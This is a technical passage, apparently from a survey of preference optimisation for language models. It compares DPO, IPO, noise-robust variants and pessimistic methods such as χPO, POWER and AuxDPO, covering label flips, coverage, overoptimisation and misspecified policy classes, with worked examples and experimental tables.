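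$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(u-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+u^2\Big] = \Big(u-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The last term is constant. What remains, $\big(u-\frac{1}{2\beta}\big)^2$, is the loss for identity preference optimisation (IPO). After one verdict for A its optimum is $u = 1/(2\beta)$, and the policy gives A a probability of $\sigma(1/(2\beta))$. For the running example, the exact optima give A these probabilities:

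| Loss and data | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, unlimited verdicts | 98.3% | 60.0% | 51.0% |
| DPO, one verdict for A | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| IPO, unlimited verdicts | 73.1% | 52.5% | 50.2% |
| IPO, one verdict for A | 99.3% | 62.2% | 51.2% |

IPO also treats the one verdict as a unanimous preference, but it limits how far such a preference can move the policy. The limit is loose when $\beta$ is small, and a verdict for B moves the policy just as far in the wrong direction. IPO and DPO have different population minimisers, so IPO isn't simply a less noisy estimate of the same policy.

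### The bandit experiments

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested both losses on a toy problem with three actions and no prompt. The policy was a softmax of three free parameters, so it could fit any set of verdicts. They trained it for 18,000 steps using the Adam optimiser, with a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

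In the first dataset, action $a$ beats $b$, $b$ beats $c$ and $a$ beats $c$, once each. DPO moved all the probability to $a$ at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when $\beta$ was large. With a uniform reference, the exact IPO solution gives $a$, $b$ and $c$ probabilities of 45%, 32% and 23% at $\beta = 1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, the probability of $a$ rises to 96%.

In a second experiment, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues included an action, $c$, that never wins. They report that DPO drove its probability to zero at every $\beta$, while under IPO the probability changed gradually with $\beta$. The dataset printed for this experiment doesn't fit the result. It contains only $a$ over $b$ and $b$ over $a$, so neither loss depends on the score of $c$, and the run probably included a comparison that $c$ lost. The first experiment is enough to confirm the argument for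 a policy with a free parameter per action, but it is little evidence about language models, which they left to future work.

### Why a language model may stop short of the extreme

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) show in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that with one pair and one verdict per prompt, the DPO minimiser is independent of the reference policy at every $\beta$, whereas IPO's is not. They also observe that real DPO models still reflect their reference policy, and more so as $\beta$ increases. They attribute this to constraints that the analysis leaves out, including early stopping, weight decay and limited capacity.

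With early stopping, $\beta$ affects the final policy again. Suppose training on the pair stops when the loss reaches 0.01, which requires $\beta u \approx 4.6$. The policy then gives A a probability of 99% at $\beta = 1$ but only 61% at $\beta = 10$. Both probabilities would approach 100% with more training, but the policy has moved much less at $\beta = 10$ when training stops.

Shared parameters also help, because the network pools labels across pairs, as a reward model does. If 60% of people prefer the more detailed response in each of 1,000 pairs, a parameter shared by all the pairs settles near the correct log-odds of 0.41. The log-odds grow without bound only for distinctions that the network can memorise pair by pair. A model with billions of parameters can memorise a great many, but *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that networks learn general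 patterns first and fit noisy examples later, which is another reason to stop training early.

These constraints can make DPO and the KL-penalised reward objective produce different policies. Hu and colleagues added the same weight-decay penalty to both in a toy problem. The policies were the same without the penalty and moved apart as it grew. So although early stopping can prevent the collapse, the derivation of DPO from the ideal tilted policy no longer explains what the stopped model has learned.

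Label smoothing changes the loss itself. In the version called conservative DPO (cDPO), each verdict counts with weight $1-\varepsilon$ for the recorded winner and $\varepsilon$ for the loser:

$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta u)-\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta u).$$

After one verdict, the optimum is $\sigma(\beta u) = 1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A's probability is 90% at $\beta = 1$ and 55% at $\beta = 10$. The method also introduces a small bias that more data will not remove. With unlimited verdicts and $\beta = 1$, A's probability is 58% instead of 60%.

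### Flipped labels

Developers also use label smoothing against label flips, where the recorded verdict contradicts the annotator's real preference. *RE-PO* (ICLR 2026) lists annotator errors, inconsistent instructions and adversarial feedback among the causes of such noise. It differs from the disagreement of the 40% of people who choose B, who are not making a mistake and whom the Bradley-Terry model allows for.

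If a share $\varepsilon$ of verdicts flip, a true preference of $p$ appears in the data as $(1-\varepsilon)p+\varepsilon(1-p)$. With 20% flips, a 90% preference looks like 74%. Unlimited data would not fix this, because the flips also shift the population minimiser towards a tie. The minimiser still ranks the two responses correctly as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, proposed a loss, rDPO, that cancels the shift:

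$$\frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(\beta u)+\varepsilon\log\sigma(-\beta u)}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

Averaged over the random flips, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on clean labels, so the two have the same population minimiser. For log-linear policies with bounded parameters and good coverage, rDPO also has a finite-sample error bound of order $\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $\varepsilon$ is the flip rate. To match the bound for clean data, rDPO therefore needs about 1.6 times as many comparisons at 10% flips, 2.8 times as many at 20% and 25 times as many at 40%.

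On a single label, rDPO is more extreme than DPO. The DPO gradient pushes winner and loser apart with a weight of $1-\sigma(\beta u)$, which fades as the policy fits the label. Chowdhury and colleagues show that rDPO adds a constant $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$ to this weight, which is 0.125 at 10% flips and 2 at 40%. The push therefore never fades to zero, and the loss has no lower bound. cDPO instead subtracts $\varepsilon$ from the weight, so its push stops at a finite $u$. Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes harder in the wrong direction on flipped labels, but argue that the average push is right because most labels are not flipped. Their theorem assumes bounded parameters, which prevents $u$ from growing without limit.

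"Provably Robust DPO" reports an early test of these losses on language models. GPT-2 Large was trained to continue film reviews positively, using 10,000 comparisons labelled by a sentiment classifier, with 40% of the labels flipped. The same classifier scored the results. After 1,000 steps the mean score was 0.99 for rDPO, the same as for DPO on clean labels, against 0.88 for DPO on the flipped labels, 0.83 for cDPO and 0.82 for IPO. IPO's finite target gave no advantage here, though the flips were exactly the kind rDPO assumes. On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the flip rate was unknown and $\varepsilon$ was set to 0.1, rDPO's gain over DPO was smaller. DPO improved the win rate of Llama-2-7B by 46% over the starting model, and rDPO by 51%.

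### Flip rates that vary between pairs

Both corrections assume that every verdict has the same probability of being flipped, and the theory for rDPO also assumes that the developer knows this probability. In practice, Chowdhury and colleagues choose it by cross-validation. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) lets the probability depend on which of the two listed responses won, but this is equivalent to using a single probability because the order in which a pair is listed is arbitrary.

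Label noise is harder to correct when the flip rate depends on content. Suppose annotators misread one type of long answer so often that 60% of their verdicts on it flip. An 80% preference then appears as 44%, and a correction that uses the dataset-wide average flip rate of 10% still ranks the answers in the wrong order.

In December 2025 Xu and colleagues introduced FA-DPO, which estimates a separate flip probability $\varepsilon_x$ for each pair. A logistic model predicts it from the lengths of the responses, how improbable the language model finds them, and the gap between their DPO rewards. With $p = \sigma(\beta u)$, the loss is

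$$-\log\big((1-\varepsilon_x)\,p+\varepsilon_x(1-p)\big).$$

FA-DPO alternates between training the flip model and training the policy. Verdicts that are very improbable under the policy have little effect on the policy's gradient. If $\varepsilon_x = 0.2$ and the policy gives the recorded verdict a 1% chance, the gradient has about 3% of its weight under DPO. But for a single verdict with $\varepsilon_x$ below one half, the loss is still smallest at $p = 1$, so FA-DPO doesn't remove the infinite log-odds.

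Xu and colleagues tested it on Pythia-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. Accuracy below is the share of clean test pairs the model ranks correctly. Win rate is how often a judge model picks its answers over the starting model's, with ties counting as half a win.

| Method | UltraFeedback accuracy at 0 / 20 / 40% flips | HH_Golden win rate at 0 / 20 / 40% flips |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 68.2 / 58.6 / 51.9 | 87.0 / 30.0 / 26.9 |
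| cDPO | 67.2 / 59.0 / 53.9 | 88.4 / 62.3 / 49.1 |
| rDPO | 70.1 / 61.7 / 47.7 | 77.3 / 53.6 / 54.1 |
| FA-DPO | 73.1 / 69.8 / 70.8 | 88.7 / 82.9 / 78.6 |

On HH_Golden, flipping 10% of the labels cut DPO's win rate to 34%, although its accuracy was still 93.5%. On UltraFeedback, by contrast, DPO's accuracy on test pairs was barely above chance with 40% of labels flipped, but its win rate was 64%, close to the 67% it had without added flips. FA-DPO also helped larger models. With 40% of labels flipped on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B had a win rate of 69% with FA-DPO and 56% with DPO, while Mistral-7B had 59% with FA-DPO and 35% with DPO.

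The simulated noise favours FA-DPO. Xu and colleagues scored each pair with a random logistic model of the same kinds of features that FA-DPO uses and flipped every pair whose score passed a threshold, so the flips were highly predictable. They did make the task harder by giving FA-DPO only the length features. Their theory also doesn't cover learning the flip model and the policy together. One theorem shows that FA-DPO recovers the clean minimiser if the flip probabilities are right, and another shows that the flip model converges if the policy's preferences are already right.

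Two papers from 2026 limit the influence of suspicious pairs on each update instead of estimating flip rates. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) reports higher accuracy than noise-corrected losses under both random and length-dependent flips. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that cDPO and rDPO still perform noticeably worse as the flip rate approaches 30% on a safety dataset, and that its own method degrades less. Both papers tested their own methods and used artificial flips.

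The share of real verdicts that are flips is much less certain. *ROPO* (2024) cites studies that put preference noise at 20–40%, but it counts both incorrect and ambiguous preferences as noise. Verdicts alone cannot distinguish the two, since a 60/40 split could be real disagreement or a unanimous preference with 40% of verdicts flipped. If a developer applies rDPO with $\varepsilon = 0.4$ to a 60/40 split that reflects real disagreement, the corrected preference is 100%, and the log-odds are again infinite even with unlimited data.

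## Rarely compared responses and the case for pessimism

A misleading verdict does the most harm when it is about a response that annotators rarely compare, because few other verdicts can outweigh it. The optimiser adds to the harm because it searches for the responses with the highest estimated scores, and a response is more likely to be among them if its score is too high by chance than if it is too low.

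### Why the winner's score is too high

Suppose a reward model scores 1,000 equally good responses, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 0.5. The errors cancel on average, but the response with the highest score is the one with the largest positive error, and it will look about 1.6 points better than it is. This overestimate is about 0.8 points for ten responses and 2.4 for a million, so choosing from more responses makes the top score less reliable even if each estimate is as accurate as before.

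The KL penalty reduces this effect. If there are very many responses and the reference policy gives them all equal probability, the reward model overrates the responses of the ideal tilted policy by $s^2/\beta$ on average, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors. For $s = 0.5$, this is 0.25 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.5 at $\beta = 0.5$.

None of this matters while the responses are equally good. Suppose instead that one response is truly 1 point better than the other 999, and that annotators have compared it so often that its estimate has almost no error. Some other response will almost certainly have a higher estimate, so a policy that picks the highest estimate will choose a response that is 1 point worse. A cautious developer could subtract two standard errors from every estimate before picking. The estimate for the well-compared response would barely change, the others would each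 fall by 1 point, and the chance of a wrong pick would drop to about 3%. Ranking options by a value they probably exceed, instead of by the best guess, is called pessimism in reinforcement learning.

### Low error on the data, high regret

The regret of a policy is the amount by which its average true reward falls short of the best policy's. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, show that a reward model can fit its data well and still lead to high regret. They assume that a response's score is a weighted sum of $d$ known features, and they fit the weights with the usual logistic loss. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the root-mean-square error in the predicted score differences, taken over the pairs in the dataset, is at most of order

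$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}},$$

multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the scores. The estimate therefore converges, but only in a sense that gives each pair as much weight as it has in the data.

Their counterexample has four responses. The true weights of the two features that matter are $-1$ and $0.1$.

| Response | Features | True score |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 1) | −0.9 |
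| $a_2$ | (1, 0) | −1.0 |
| $a_3$ | (0, 0) | 0 |
| $a_4$ | (0, 1) | 0.1 |

Annotators compare $a_2$ with $a_3$ once and $a_1$ with $a_2$ in all other comparisons. Although $a_2$ is one point worse than $a_3$, it has a 27% chance of winning their only comparison. If it wins, the fitted weight of the first feature rises to the permitted maximum of about 1.4, instead of $-1$. A greedy policy, which always picks the response with the highest estimate, then chooses $a_1$ and has a regret of 1.0, close to the maximum possible regret of 1.1.

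With 10,000 comparisons, the reward model's error in this case is typically about 0.02 on 9,999 of them and 2.4 on the other, so the root-mean-square error is only 0.03. A million comparisons would lower the root-mean-square error further but leave the regret unchanged. Zhu and colleagues state that the expected regret is at least 0.1 for any $n > 1$, though their proof uses $n > 500$.

The example doesn't contradict consistency, because the share of comparisons between $a_2$ and $a_3$ shrinks as the dataset grows. If that share stayed at 1%, 10,000 comparisons would include about 100 between $a_2$ and $a_3$, and $a_2$ would have practically no chance of winning most of those. But language-model data may resemble the example more closely than the fixed-share case, since each new prompt brings responses that annotators see only once.

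### Judging a policy by its worst plausible reward

The pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues starts from the set of all weights that are statistically compatible with the data. It values each policy under the weights in that set that are least favourable to it, and then picks the policy with the highest value. For a policy with average features $\bar\phi_\pi$, this value is

$$\hat J(\pi)=\hat\theta^{\top}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)-f\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_\pi-v)\big\|.$$

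Here $\hat\theta$ is the fitted weights, $v$ is a baseline such as the features of a common response, and $\Sigma$ records how much the features differ within the compared pairs. The radius $f$ of the set shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. The penalty is large when a policy differs from the baseline in ways the compared pairs rarely do. (If $\Sigma$ has no inverse, the method adds a small constant to its diagonal.)

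In the counterexample, with $a_3$ as the baseline, the penalty on $a_1$ doesn't shrink as $n$ grows, because it depends on a single comparison. The penalty on $a_4$ falls like $1/\sqrt n$, so the method eventually chooses $a_4$. Until then it may choose $a_3$, which is only 0.1 worse.

The regret of the pessimistic policy is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\bar\phi_{\pi^\star}-v)\big\|,$$

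again times a factor exponential in the range of scores. In this bound $\pi^\star$ is the policy with the highest true reward, with no KL penalty. The second factor measures how well the data cover that one policy. It is close to 1 in the counterexample even though $a_4$ never appears in the dataset, because $a_4$ differs from $a_3$ in exactly the way $a_1$ differs from $a_2$. Zhu and colleagues also prove that, apart from constants, no method can guarantee a better dependence on coverage, $d$ and $n$ in this setting.

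They admit that their procedure may not be directly usable with neural network reward models. They suggest relying instead on the regularisation that developers already use to keep a policy close to the original model, for which they say their analysis gives a theoretical rationale. Later work disputes that the usual KL penalty is strong enough for this.

### Covering one good policy or all of them

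Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, measure coverage by

$$C_\pi=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right],$$

on the assumption that the reference policy wrote the compared responses. A policy that always gives a response the reference gives half the time has $C_\pi = 2$. If the reference gives that response once in 1,000 times, then $C_\pi = 1{,}000$.

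A method without pessimism might select any policy in its class, so its guarantee depends on the largest $C_\pi$ in the class. A pessimistic method can have a guarantee that depends only on the $C_\pi$ of the policy it is measured against. The number of comparisons needed for a given accuracy is roughly proportional to this coefficient, so a coefficient of 1,000 requires about 500 times as much data as a coefficient of 2.

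To show that the KL penalty is too weak, Huang and colleagues construct a problem with one common response and two very rare ones. The reference gives the common response half the time, and its true score is 0.5. Each rare response has probability $1/(2n)$. One scores 1 and the other 0, but the developer doesn't know which. All remaining responses score 0. In about 14% of datasets, neither rare response appears in any comparison, so the data don't show which is better and the fitted reward may pick the wrong one.

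No method can find the good rare response from such data, but a sensible policy could still choose the common one. The table gives the exact optima for $n = 1{,}000$ when the fitted reward ranks the two rare responses in the wrong order. The last two columns use χPO, the method that Huang and colleagues propose.

| β | KL penalty: bad response | KL penalty: common response | χPO: bad response | χPO: common response |
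|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 13% | 87% | 0.3% | 96% |
| 0.05 | 96% | 4% | 0.5% | 99% |
| 0.02 | 100% | 0% | 1.2% | 99% |

A larger $\beta$ would protect the KL-penalised policy but also keep it from using what the data do establish. In a version with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that no choice of $\beta$ lets DPO's regret shrink faster than about $1/\log n$ in the worst case, while χPO achieves $1/\sqrt n$. Ignoring constants, with a million comparisons these rates give 0.07 for DPO and 0.001 for χPO.

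In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) object that the construction requires the fitted model to change its scores for responses that appear in no comparison, which gradient-based training would not do in such a simple problem. Huang and colleagues say the failure comes from function approximation, meaning that the model class ties the scores of different responses together. A neural network also does this, but it need not extrapolate in such an unlucky direction.

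### One extra term in DPO

By the inequality in the background section, the reward model's error on a policy's own responses is at most its error on the training data times $\sqrt{1+\chi^2}$, where $1+\chi^2$ equals the coefficient $C_\pi$. The remedy, penalising the χ² divergence, therefore limits how much optimisation can magnify the reward model's errors.

χPO penalises the sum of the χ² and KL divergences. Write $z = \pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Where DPO takes the reward to be $\beta\log z$, up to a constant for each prompt, χPO takes it to be $\beta(z+\log z)$, so the loss for one comparison becomes

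$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(z_w+\log z_w)-\beta(z_l+\log z_l)\big).$$

The method also clips the difference inside $\sigma$ to twice the reward range in either direction. It keeps the KL term because an optimum under the χ² penalty alone can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the rearrangement that turns a policy into a reward then fails. The logarithm in the KL term keeps every probability positive.

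The extra $z$ makes large increases in probability much harder to obtain. Suppose $\beta = 0.05$ and a response should have a reward 1 point higher than another whose probability hasn't changed. Its probability would have to rise by a factor of $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, under DPO, but only by a factor of 18 under χPO.

Huang and colleagues prove that with a suitable $\beta$, χPO's true reward falls short of any chosen policy $\pi$ by at most the order of

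$$V_{\max}\,e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\pi}\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, $R_{\max}$ is the largest true reward, and $V_{\max}$ bounds the reward differences that the policies imply. The theorem requires Bradley-Terry preferences, comparisons between responses drawn from the reference policy, and a class that contains the exact optimum of the penalised objective. The best $\beta$ also depends on $C_\pi$, which nobody knows in advance. A $\beta$ that doesn't depend on it still gives a guarantee, but with $C_\pi$ in place of its square root.

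The theorem is good evidence that coverage of one policy can be enough. But its exponential factor, like the one in the older guarantees for online RLHF, makes it a poor guide to how much data a real system needs. At $R_{\max} = 3$, the factor multiplies the number of comparisons by about 163,000.

Huang and colleagues compared χPO with DPO on TL;DR, a dataset for training models to summarise posts. These are some of their win rates, averaged over three random seeds:

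| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The top row uses settings the paper describes as standard for DPO, and the gap there is smaller than the standard errors of 1.3 and 2.1 points. χPO's advantage is that its performance degrades little when the penalty is weak or training runs too long. A developer who tunes DPO carefully might gain little from switching.

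### Imitation as a form of pessimism

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, derive pessimism differently. They look for the policy that does best against an adversary who chooses the reward. The adversary tries to minimise the policy's reward but also has to fit the comparisons, so it can lower a response's score only where the data leave that score uncertain. Under certain conditions the solution has a simple form, called regularized preference optimization (RPO), which adds a supervised loss to the DPO loss. The supervised loss trains the model to imitate a well-covered set of responses, such as the preferred responses in the dataset.

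They illustrate the effect with three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 45%, 45% and 10%, and the only comparison is a win for $a$ over $b$. The DPO loss is smallest when $b$ has probability zero, regardless of how the rest is divided between $a$ and $c$, so a policy that gives the worst response 50% can minimise it. Among the policies that minimise the DPO loss, the supervised loss is smallest for the one that gives $a$ 100%.

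But RPO still relies entirely on the result of a single comparison. With these rewards, $b$ would win the comparison 38% of the time, and RPO would then assign all probability to $b$. This would give a reward of 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

The theory behind RPO has a gap too. Liu and colleagues prove a finite-sample guarantee for the adversarial problem, where the policy is chosen first and the adversary responds. The practical loss comes from swapping that order. Huang and colleagues point out that the known proofs that this swap is valid need a convex class of rewards, where any weighted average of two rewards in the class is also in it. A class of neural networks doesn't generally have this property. In their two-prompt problem, the practical loss can fail as badly as DPO at every setting.

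### Good responses that lose by chance

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two types of reward hacking. In Type I, a poor, rarely compared response looks good, and training promotes it. In Type II, a good but rarely compared response looks poor, and training suppresses it even though the initial model favoured it.

They prove both failures in problems with three responses, rewards between 0 and 1 and a bounded policy class, so infinite scores do not cause the failures. In their Type I example, DPO, IPO and χPO (with $\beta$ up to 1/3) have at least a 10% chance of regret above 0.15, however large the dataset. In the Type II example, the initial policy is already the best in the class, and training has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. DPO with a supervised loss also fails in this example.

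χPO can fail despite its theorem because these examples draw the comparisons from somewhere other than the reference policy. That is common in practice, since developers often reuse datasets of other models' responses. A policy can then stay close to the reference and still favour responses about which the data contain almost nothing.

Rashidinejad and Tian's method, POWER, also maximises reward against an adversary. It replaces the KL penalty with a weighted entropy, which rewards the policy for spreading its probability over many responses. They weight each response by the inverse of its length. The practical loss divides log-probabilities by response length and includes a supervised term. POWER's guarantee holds for comparisons from any source, and its policy competes with any policy that the dataset covers well. POWER finds the best policy in the Type I example but loses more than 0.2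 in the Type II example.

Pessimism discourages a policy from favouring rare responses, so it can't restore a good one that the data have made look bad. Rashidinejad and Tian therefore add dynamic labels. Each pair's label starts at the recorded preference and moves gradually towards the value at which the pair would stop changing the policy. If annotators compared a pair often, the policy learns their preference before the label has moved far. If they compared it rarely, the label nears that value before the policy has changed much, so the policy stays close to the initial model on that pair. The method therefore assumes that the initial model is more reliable than a handful of comparisons.

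The experiments tested POWER with and without dynamic labels on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The table gives length-controlled win rates against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, an instruction-following benchmark. In the "existing data" columns, the comparisons come from a published dataset, and in the "own responses" columns, the initial model generated the responses and a reward model ranked them.

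| Method | HelpSteer2, existing data | UltraFeedback, existing data | HelpSteer2, own responses | UltraFeedback, own responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 18.5 | 22.5 | 40.9 | 44.2 |
| DPO + supervised loss | 18.3 | 19.1 | 39.9 | 46.0 |
| χPO | 11.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 44.3 |
| SimPO | 25.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| POWER | 29.6 | 23.7 | 43.5 | 46.9 |
| POWER + dynamic labels | 31.5 | 27.0 | 47.2 | 49.0 |

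χPO trails DPO badly on existing data but matches or slightly beats it on the model's own responses, which is what one would expect from a method whose guarantee requires comparisons from the reference policy. The supervised loss helps in only one of the four columns, although Liu and colleagues report consistent gains over DPO in their own tests.

SimPO is a variant of DPO that divides log-probabilities by length and drops the reference policy, but has no pessimistic term. Without dynamic labels, POWER beats SimPO by 4.2 and 3.7 points in two columns and is within a point of it in the others. Much of POWER's lead over DPO may therefore come from its treatment of length. Dynamic labels add 1.9 to 3.7 points in every column and may also help to preserve skills the model already has. After training on the existing HelpSteer2 data, accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 13.7 points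 with SimPO, 4.6 with DPO and 0.6 with POWER with dynamic labels.

### Agreement between separately trained policies

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, May 2026) proposes PEPO, a method that also avoids assuming that the comparisons come from the reference policy. PEPO splits the dataset into equal parts and trains a separate DPO-style policy on each. Apart from a correction that puts the policies on a common scale, it gives each response the lowest probability that any of the policies gives it, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to one.

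In the simplest case, a bad response that wins its only comparison becomes more probable under one policy and is unchanged under the others, so the lucky win does not raise the minimum. A good response that loses its only comparison becomes less probable under one policy, which lowers the minimum. PEPO therefore seems to protect against Type I failures but not Type II.

Computing the rescaled probabilities exactly is infeasible, so PEPO draws a response from one of the policies and accepts it with a probability that depends on how closely the others agree. Six attempts are enough to produce an answer 95% of the time if the minimum probabilities sum to 0.5, but about 300 are needed if they sum to 0.01. The guarantee depends only on coverage of one good policy, but it applies to the tabular case, which has finitely many prompts and responses and a free parameter for each pair. Barla and colleagues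 report consistent improvements over DPO on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and good results on one with 34 billion.

### What pessimism gives up

Suppose one of the rarely compared responses in the opening example is truly 1.5 points better than the rest, and so half a point better than the well-compared one. If we deduct two standard errors, it overtakes the well-compared response only 16% of the time. With four times as many comparisons of the better response, this rises to 50%, and with sixteen times as many, to 98%. A pessimistic method will therefore usually pass over an unusual but excellent answer until somebody collects more data on it. For developers who can gather new comparisons, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking annotators about the pairs whose differences the existing data cover least.

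The guarantees also require preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that for general preferences, it is not enough for the data to cover one good policy. They construct two problems that differ only in people's preferences, each with an ideal policy that the data cover well, and show that every algorithm does badly on at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

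Even when Bradley-Terry holds, the class that the method fits has to contain the true reward or the optimal policy. Pessimism subtracts an allowance for sampling error from the estimated reward, and this allowance shrinks as comparisons accumulate. Suppose the class can't represent the true reward and overrates some kind of response by 0.5. After enough comparisons, the standard error might be 0.001. Subtracting two standard errors would lower the estimate by only 0.002, so the policy would favour those responses almost as strongly as a greedy policy would. For non-linear reward models, the error bound of Zhu and colleagues contains a term that doesn't shrink with more data even when the class contains the true reward, and they leave its removal as an open problem.

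## DPO and two-stage RLHF when the model classes are restricted

With unlimited comparisons, two-stage RLHF and DPO reach the same policy if the reward class contains the true reward and the policy class contains the ideal tilted policy. A real network has far fewer weights than there are possible prompts and responses, so either condition can fail. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, study DPO when the policy class is too small. They keep everything else ideal by assuming that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, the data are unlimited and the optimiser finds the exact minimum.

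### The closest reward in the class

DPO can only fit the rewards implied by policies in the class, $h_\theta = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. If the policy has $d$ parameters, these rewards form a surface of at most $d$ dimensions. The space of all rewards has one dimension for every combination of prompt and response, so the true reward will usually lie off the surface.

Gopalan and colleagues show which point on the surface DPO finds. If the data contain $n_{y,y'}$ comparisons between responses $y$ and $y'$, the population minimiser is the policy that minimises

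$$\sum_{y,y'} n_{y,y'}\;\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*(y\succ y')\,\big\|\,p_\theta(y\succ y')\big).$$

Here $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $p_\theta$ is the one the policy implies, and each KL divergence compares the distributions they give over the two possible verdicts on a single pair. The result follows because the average logistic loss on a pair equals this divergence plus a term that doesn't depend on the policy.

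If some policy in the class gets every probability right, all the terms are zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise, a better fit on one pair reduces accuracy on another, and the counts determine the trade-off. DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the surface, with more weight on pairs that annotators compared more often. The sum doesn't measure how much reward the resulting policy earns.

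### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues construct an example in which this compromise makes the policy worse than the reference policy it started from. Three responses have true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy gives them probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and 1, and the reference policy has $\theta = 0$, so each response starts with probability one third. The implied rewards are $\beta\theta$, $-\beta\theta$ and 0.

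No value of $\theta$ fits all three preferences. Matching the first response's true 1-point lead over the third requires $\beta\theta = 1$, matching its 1-point deficit to the second requires $\beta\theta = -0.5$, and matching the second's 2-point lead over the third requires $\beta\theta = -2$. If almost all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits that pair and sets $\beta\theta$ to about 1, so $\theta$ is about 0.1 when $\beta = 10$.

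Two-stage RLHF learns the true rewards and then looks for the best policy in the same class, which has $\theta \approx -0.053$.

| Policy (β = 10) | First response | Second response | Third response | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO | 36.7% | 30.1% | 33.2% | 0.97 |
| Two-stage RLHF, same policy class | 31.6% | 35.1% | 33.3% | 1.02 |
| Ideal tilted policy | 33.2% | 36.7% | 30.1% | 1.07 |

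DPO has made the best response less likely and lowered the expected reward, even though the data are unlimited and contain no labelling errors. Adding more comparisons in the same proportions would leave $\theta$ at 0.1. Poor coverage isn't the cause either, since the reference policy produces each response a third of the time. The changes are small because $\beta = 10$ keeps every policy close to the reference. At $\beta = 1$, the expected reward is 0.85 under DPO and 1.42 under two-stage RLHF.

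Two-stage RLHF cannot lower the expected reward in this way if its reward model is accurate and its optimiser is exact. The reference policy belongs to the policy class and has zero KL penalty. The chosen policy must score at least as well on the penalised objective, so its expected reward must be at least as high as the reference policy's.

The reversal depends on the lopsided counts. When the three pairs are equally common, DPO finds $\theta \approx -0.043$ and raises the expected reward to 1.01, almost as much as two-stage RLHF does. DPO lowers the expected reward only when more than about 65% of comparisons are between the first and third responses, if the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs. Drawing both responses from the reference policy, as most of the theory assumes, would make the three pairs equally common here, so the example applies to datasets built in other ways,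 such as collections of other models' responses.

### Extra variables that absorb the misfit

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, relies on the fact that different rewards can lead two-stage RLHF to the same policy. If we add 1.5 points to both the first and the second response in the example, the best $\theta$ barely changes, because a small change in $\theta$ takes from one of them about as much probability as it gives to the other. When $\beta$ is large, adding an offset $\delta(y)$ to the reward leaves the best policy approximately unchanged if

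$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big]=0.$$

AuxDPO adds such offsets to the DPO reward and fits them together with the policy:

$$-\log\sigma\big(h_\theta(x,y_w)-h_\theta(x,y_l)+\delta(x,y_w)-\delta(x,y_l)\big).$$

In the example, the constraint requires equal offsets for the first two responses. AuxDPO can then represent the true rewards (1, 2, 0) as the sum of (−0.5, 0.5, 0), which the policy can express, and the offsets (1.5, 1.5, 0), so it fits all three preferences exactly. The solution has $\theta = -0.05$, close to the two-stage optimum. The counts no longer affect the population minimiser if the data link all three responses. If annotators compared only the first and third, many combinations of $\theta$ and offsets would fit equally well.

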